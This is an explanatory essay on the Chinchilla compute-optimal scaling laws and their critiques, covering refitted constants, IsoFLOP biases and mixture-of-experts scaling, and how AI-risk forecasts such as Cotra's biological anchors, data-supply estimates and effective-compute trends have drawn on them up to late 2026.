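The Chinchilla paper's fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them. This made the values so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead researchers confirmed. The early stop also explains the paper's very narrow confidence interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

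With the refitted constants, the best use of Gopher's budget is a model with about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla. The published constants gave 32 billion parameters. The refit also shrinks the predicted loss gap between Kaplan et al.'s split and Chinchilla's from 0.08 to 0.04 nats. The best split now needs about 30% of the compute to match the loss of Kaplan et al.'s split, up from a seventh. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.3% below Gopher's, while the measured gap on web pages was 3.5%. If the refit is right, Chinchilla's better optimizer and other changes probably accounted for more of its advantage than the original formula implied.

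Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the models' stated dimensions. They refitted the formula under three interpretations of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. Multiplying every count by a constant shifted the ratio but kept it flat across budgets. Adding a constant to every count made the ratio change with the budget, much as leaving out an embedding table does. Their analysis shows that the result is robust to errors in the counts, but it can't detect faults in the training runs.

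### Biases in current estimates

The IsoFLOP method is now among the most widely used ways to estimate the frontier, and Meta used it to plan Llama 3. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can be wrong even on data without noise. At each budget, the curve of loss against log model size is symmetric only if α equals β. Otherwise the minimum of the fitted parabola differs from the true minimum, and the error grows as the tested sizes span a wider range. With Chinchilla's exponents, the error is about 4% for sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Larger errors arise when the tested sizes are not centred on the minimum.

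Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 data points off Meta's published plot. At the budget of the largest model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabolas overstated the optimal number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. Because the budget is fixed, the model is too small by the same factor, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is about 2.5 times too high. Loss changes little near the optimum, so this wastes only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. When Czech and colleagues removed curves that were off-centre or nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed.

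That comparison treats the formula as the truth, and the formula has its own critics. Because it adds a size term to a data term, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that size and data interact. They proposed

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. Their fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, the new form cut the average error for models beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other set, a public collection called Farseer, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

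The choice of formula affects the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. On the Farseer runs, this ratio falls as compute grows, and at ten times the largest budget tested, the two formulas' estimates differ by a factor of about ten. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the fitted ratio rises with compute. On the original Chinchilla data, k is close to 1, so 20 tokens per parameter remains a fair summary of those experiments, but it does not hold for every dataset and architecture. Barkeshli and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the best ratio varies with scale with a different method of setting initial values and learning rates.

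The irreducible loss, E, is even less certain. Letting k vary lowers the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03 nats on the Farseer runs, and from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau and colleagues' own runs. None of the models has a loss close enough to E for the data to determine its value.

Some experiments can't separate the size term from the data term. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the two terms shrink together, and many combinations of constants fit equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) derives a test for whether a set of runs covers enough different ratios. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed, though most of those missed the threshold by less than a factor of four. The Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily.

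### Training past the optimum

The frontier minimises only the compute used in training. Sardana and Frankle found that also counting the compute expected to be used in running the model favours smaller models trained on more text.

Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This takes 30% more training compute. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, since there is no backward pass, so the smaller model needs half as much compute to run. After it processes about 2.5 trillion tokens, this saving equals the extra training compute. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach the same loss, however much text it trained on. These figures are approximate, because high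 ratios of tokens to parameters are among the cases where Videau and colleagues found the additive formula least accurate.

According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually train small and medium-sized production models past the optimum on purpose, but often still train the largest model in a family close to it. One example is the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and a budget that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter.

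### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. "Model size" can then mean either the number of parameters that process a given token (active parameters) or the total number the developer has to store. Even the active parameter count is an imperfect guide to compute, because some operations involve no parameters.

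In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced 6N with M, the number of operations per token, so that C = M × D. They trained more than 670 models at budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Each mixture-of-experts layer had 288 experts and used eight of them for each token. The best M grew as C^0.54 and the best D as C^0.46, close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense models.

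The ratio of tokens to parameters depends heavily on which parameters one counts. At 10^20 FLOP, these laws give 3.3 billion operations per token and 31 billion tokens. At that budget, one of the shapes Wan and colleagues tested would have about 470 million active parameters and 9.3 billion total parameters, or 66 tokens per active parameter and 3.3 per total parameter. They also found that the range of designs with nearly the lowest loss widens as compute grows, so a developer short of memory can choose a model with fewer total parameters with little increase in loss.

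## What arguments about AI risk have taken from the frontier

Within months of the 2020 scaling paper, writers on AI risk were using its results to argue that dangerous AI might come sooner than most researchers expected.

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. A model with a low enough loss has general capabilities, some of them dangerous.
3. Developers will keep increasing the compute they use.
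4. So dangerous capabilities may arrive without fundamentally new ideas, and the growth of compute gives a rough date for them.

The frontier supports only the argument's claim about loss. The training runs behind it didn't measure what models could do or how much developers would spend. Critics saw this early. The 2021 essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepts from the start that loss will keep falling, but lays out much the same argument in order to reject it.

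### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3, is the best-known early statement of the hypothesis. The strong form holds that once researchers have a network design that works across many kinds of problem, they need only train larger versions of it, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data. Branwen attributed a weaker view to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one by one, although each benefits from scale.

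The argument that lower loss brings greater capability depends on what a model has left to learn. Early in training it learns letter frequencies, then words, then grammar, and each of these lowers the loss by less than the one before. Choosing the right pronoun for a person named earlier in a sentence improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice a wrong one. Branwen estimated human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and the gap between models and people at more than 0.4. On this account, the gap consists of the hard parts of language, such as causes, common sense and other people's intentions, so a model that closed it would have to understand them. Branwen also cautioned that learning these things might take more text than exists, or that a model might use its capacity to memorise facts instead.

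Branwen then extrapolated the power law fitted to the GPT-3 models, which gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. If halving GPT-2's loss had changed abilities so much, Branwen asked, what would a further 30% reduction bring? Branwen answered "I don't know" and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

The comparison with GPT-2 mixes units, since GPT-2's loss of 3.3 is in bits and GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to 25% than 50%. If anything, this strengthens Branwen's argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller drop in loss. The projection to 1.24 has a more serious problem, which is that the power law has no irreducible loss. Fits to the Chinchilla runs put the irreducible loss between 1.69 and 1.82 nats, though those runs used different text, so the figures are only roughly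 comparable. Branwen did allow that returns might diminish before the loss reached 1.24, and in 2022 judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the essay held up.

### A date from the size of the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to turn the argument into a forecast. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes the approach as treating compute as the main bottleneck, so that the date depends on when a developer can afford enough of it. For the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, Cotra estimated the requirement as

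training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model as F × H × K × P^α. F is the compute needed to run the model for one second of its experience, which she put at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to get feedback on the model's performance. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. With about 22 trillion data points and a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 7 × 10^30 FLOP. Her medians ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, mostly because she could not say whether the horizon should be seconds or years.

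Cotra relied heavily on Kaplan et al. in setting α, the exponent for how training data grows with parameter count N, near 0.8. This is close to their rule for avoiding overfitting, under which data grows as N^0.74. Along their compute-efficient frontier, data grows only as N^0.37, because data scales with compute as C^0.27 and parameter count as C^0.73. Cotra's forecast therefore never relied on the compute-efficient approach of training huge models on little text.

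DeepMind found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which raised α, the exponent relating the two, from 0.8 to 1. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) posted the result on the AI Alignment Forum as *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In the discussion, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than then-current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, which delays the forecast by a few years.

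The new rule delays Cotra's forecast even though, as nostalgebraist pointed out, it should bring real progress forward, because reaching any given loss now takes less compute. The delay arises only because she fixed the number of parameters in advance, based on the compute needed to run a brain. Her forecast therefore depends on when a model of that size can be trained, however good smaller models become. The objection's arithmetic seems right to me, but its effect was limited because Cotra had already given substantial weight to α of 1 or more.

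Applying the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter literally would also raise the starting point. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 270 times the 22 trillion data points above.

### The supply of text

Later in 2022, nostalgebraist's essay *chinchilla's wild implications* argued that data had replaced model size as the main limit on language models. The published Chinchilla formula makes the case look strong, since it predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941 nats, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.936.

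The corrected constants reverse that result. They predict a loss of 1.95 nats for the infinitely large model and 1.97 for Chinchilla. They also imply that a model with about 2 trillion parameters could match Chinchilla using 300 billion tokens and nearly seven times the compute. A shortage of text therefore raises the compute needed for progress well before it makes progress impossible.

The supply also turned out to be larger than it looked in 2022. nostalgebraist counted roughly 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, but the token budget of the largest Llama 3 model was almost five times that. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens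 would support a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, about 50 times the estimate for Grok 4. At 100 tokens per parameter, a ratio that suits models meant for heavy use, the limit falls to about 11 times the Grok 4 estimate. Cotra's brain-sized model would need 20 times the estimated stock.

Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh data, after which the benefit shrinks towards zero. The 300 trillion figure already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice.

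Text written by models is a less certain remedy. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that when each generation of models is trained on the output of the one before, the models lose the rarer features of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add the generated text to it. This removes one objection to synthetic data, but it does not establish that a generated token is as useful for training as a new human one. Synthetic data is most promising in mathematics and programming, where software can discard wrong answers.

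### From loss to capability

Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which technologies are behind the growth. They also warned against dismissing small changes in loss. If someone added a random string to every document, the loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove, and the same improvement would look smaller as a percentage. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is more meaningful, and a small reduction in that gap might bring a large change in ability.

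*larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later systems did not fit that forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites measurements by the evaluation group METR in which AI systems complete tasks that take people hours. But these systems had training beyond next-token prediction, so their success does not show that lower loss alone would have produced it.

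A more direct test asks whether compute predicts benchmark scores. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used saved versions of eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and fitted

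−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where E₀, C₀ and α are constants for each k. They then hid the results of the more expensive models and tried to predict the most expensive one. For one attempt or a hundred, the predictions were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30.

A fit based on the probability that models gave to written-out correct solutions had much steadier constants, which settled with models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. This suggests that loss on the right text carries information about ability, but the steadier constants did not make predictions of the final score more accurate overall.

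Extrapolating from the fit can also go badly wrong. With one attempt per problem, E₀ is about 2 on the school mathematics test, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. Later models with different data and training solve nearly all of these problems. The method is also hard to use for risk forecasts because it needs a test with answers that a program can mark, and many dangerous abilities have no such test.

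### Growth in compute and better methods

The supply of compute has grown much as the argument requires. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its current findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, and the estimate covers the whole market, of which the largest training run uses only a part. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, further scaling depends partly on whether developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

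Better methods add to this growth by moving the frontier. Researchers account for them with effective compute, the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a reference year. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given loss, it doubles the effective compute of every run that uses it.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, based on about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement each year. They used the Chinchilla formula but let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow exponentially with the year of publication. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance over the period than better methods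 did.

Ho and colleagues estimated that, for the largest models of the time, switching from Kaplan et al.'s allocation to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using two to four times the compute, or to between 8 and 16 months of average progress. The example also shows a weakness in measuring progress as a compute multiplier, because a new allocation exponent saves more at larger budgets and no single multiplier can describe it. Their main model gives every budget the same yearly gain, but versions they tested with changing exponents fitted almost as well.

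Some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. If methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute and stay under the threshold. A fixed threshold also doesn't reflect how well a developer divides compute between model size and training data, or how much compute the model uses once it is running. However, a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model, and the EU law lets the European Commission revise the figure.

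Cotra underestimated how fast training methods would improve, which hurt her forecast far more than the Chinchilla revision did. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later data indicated about 200%, or a tripling each year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 14 and the second by 59,000. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and said she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

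The later data imply that effective compute rises 10.7-fold a year, including growth in physical compute, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Effective compute is an input to training, though Astral Codex Ten describes this growth as AI getting 10.7 times "better" each year. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, multiplying compute by 10.7 removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

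Cotra's original median forecast was in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040, mainly because she now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of her model, it gave 2030 for human-level AI. This result matches current expectations, but the match is weak evidence for it because those expectations rest on much of the same data. The AI Futures Model, a later forecast that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises, also uses effective compute. Its original version set the amount needed for an automated programmer from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, which tied the forecast to observed ability.

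### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

The frontier describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now follow this with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can improve at solving problems this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so the pretraining curves give no estimate of what a given amount of reinforcement learning will achieve.

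A developer can also use more compute each time the model answers, by letting it reason longer or make several attempts. In one early comparison between a base model and the reasoning model built from it, the reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much per problem, and the extra length accounted for more of the improvement than the training did. Compute at answer time also mattered in the Pythia experiments, where the apparent ceiling on the pass rate disappeared and the exponent for pretraining compute rose from 0.12 to 0.38 as Schaeffer and colleagues raised the number of attempts. Extra attempts are most useful when someone can tell which of them succeeded.

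Both methods weaken the link between the frontier and the date of any dangerous capability, because capabilities could still advance if pretraining slowed for lack of text. The methods also make it harder to judge whether the scaling hypothesis was right. Astral Codex Ten treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the trend, not a new paradigm. Someone who takes "without new ideas" strictly could reply that reasoning models were a new idea, as were many of the improvements that raised effective compute threefold a year. The hypothesis is easiest to defend in a looser form, in which large neural networks remain the basis and researchers keep improving how they train and use them.

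### The dispute in late 2026

Recent measurements of capability mostly don't use loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. This is good evidence that capabilities have kept rising quickly. But the index follows the best model over time, so it cannot separate the effect of larger pretraining runs from the effects of better methods, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

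METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, forecasts that assume a constant rate of improvement in methods will put the date too late, as Cotra's did.

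In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work. Epoch AI found some support for this the same month, when it graded models on tasks from its own research. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but scored 17 points apart on these tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of them. The argument about slow adoption is strongest for economic change. It is less reassuring about misuse such as cyberattacks, because attackers do not have to wait for institutions to adapt.
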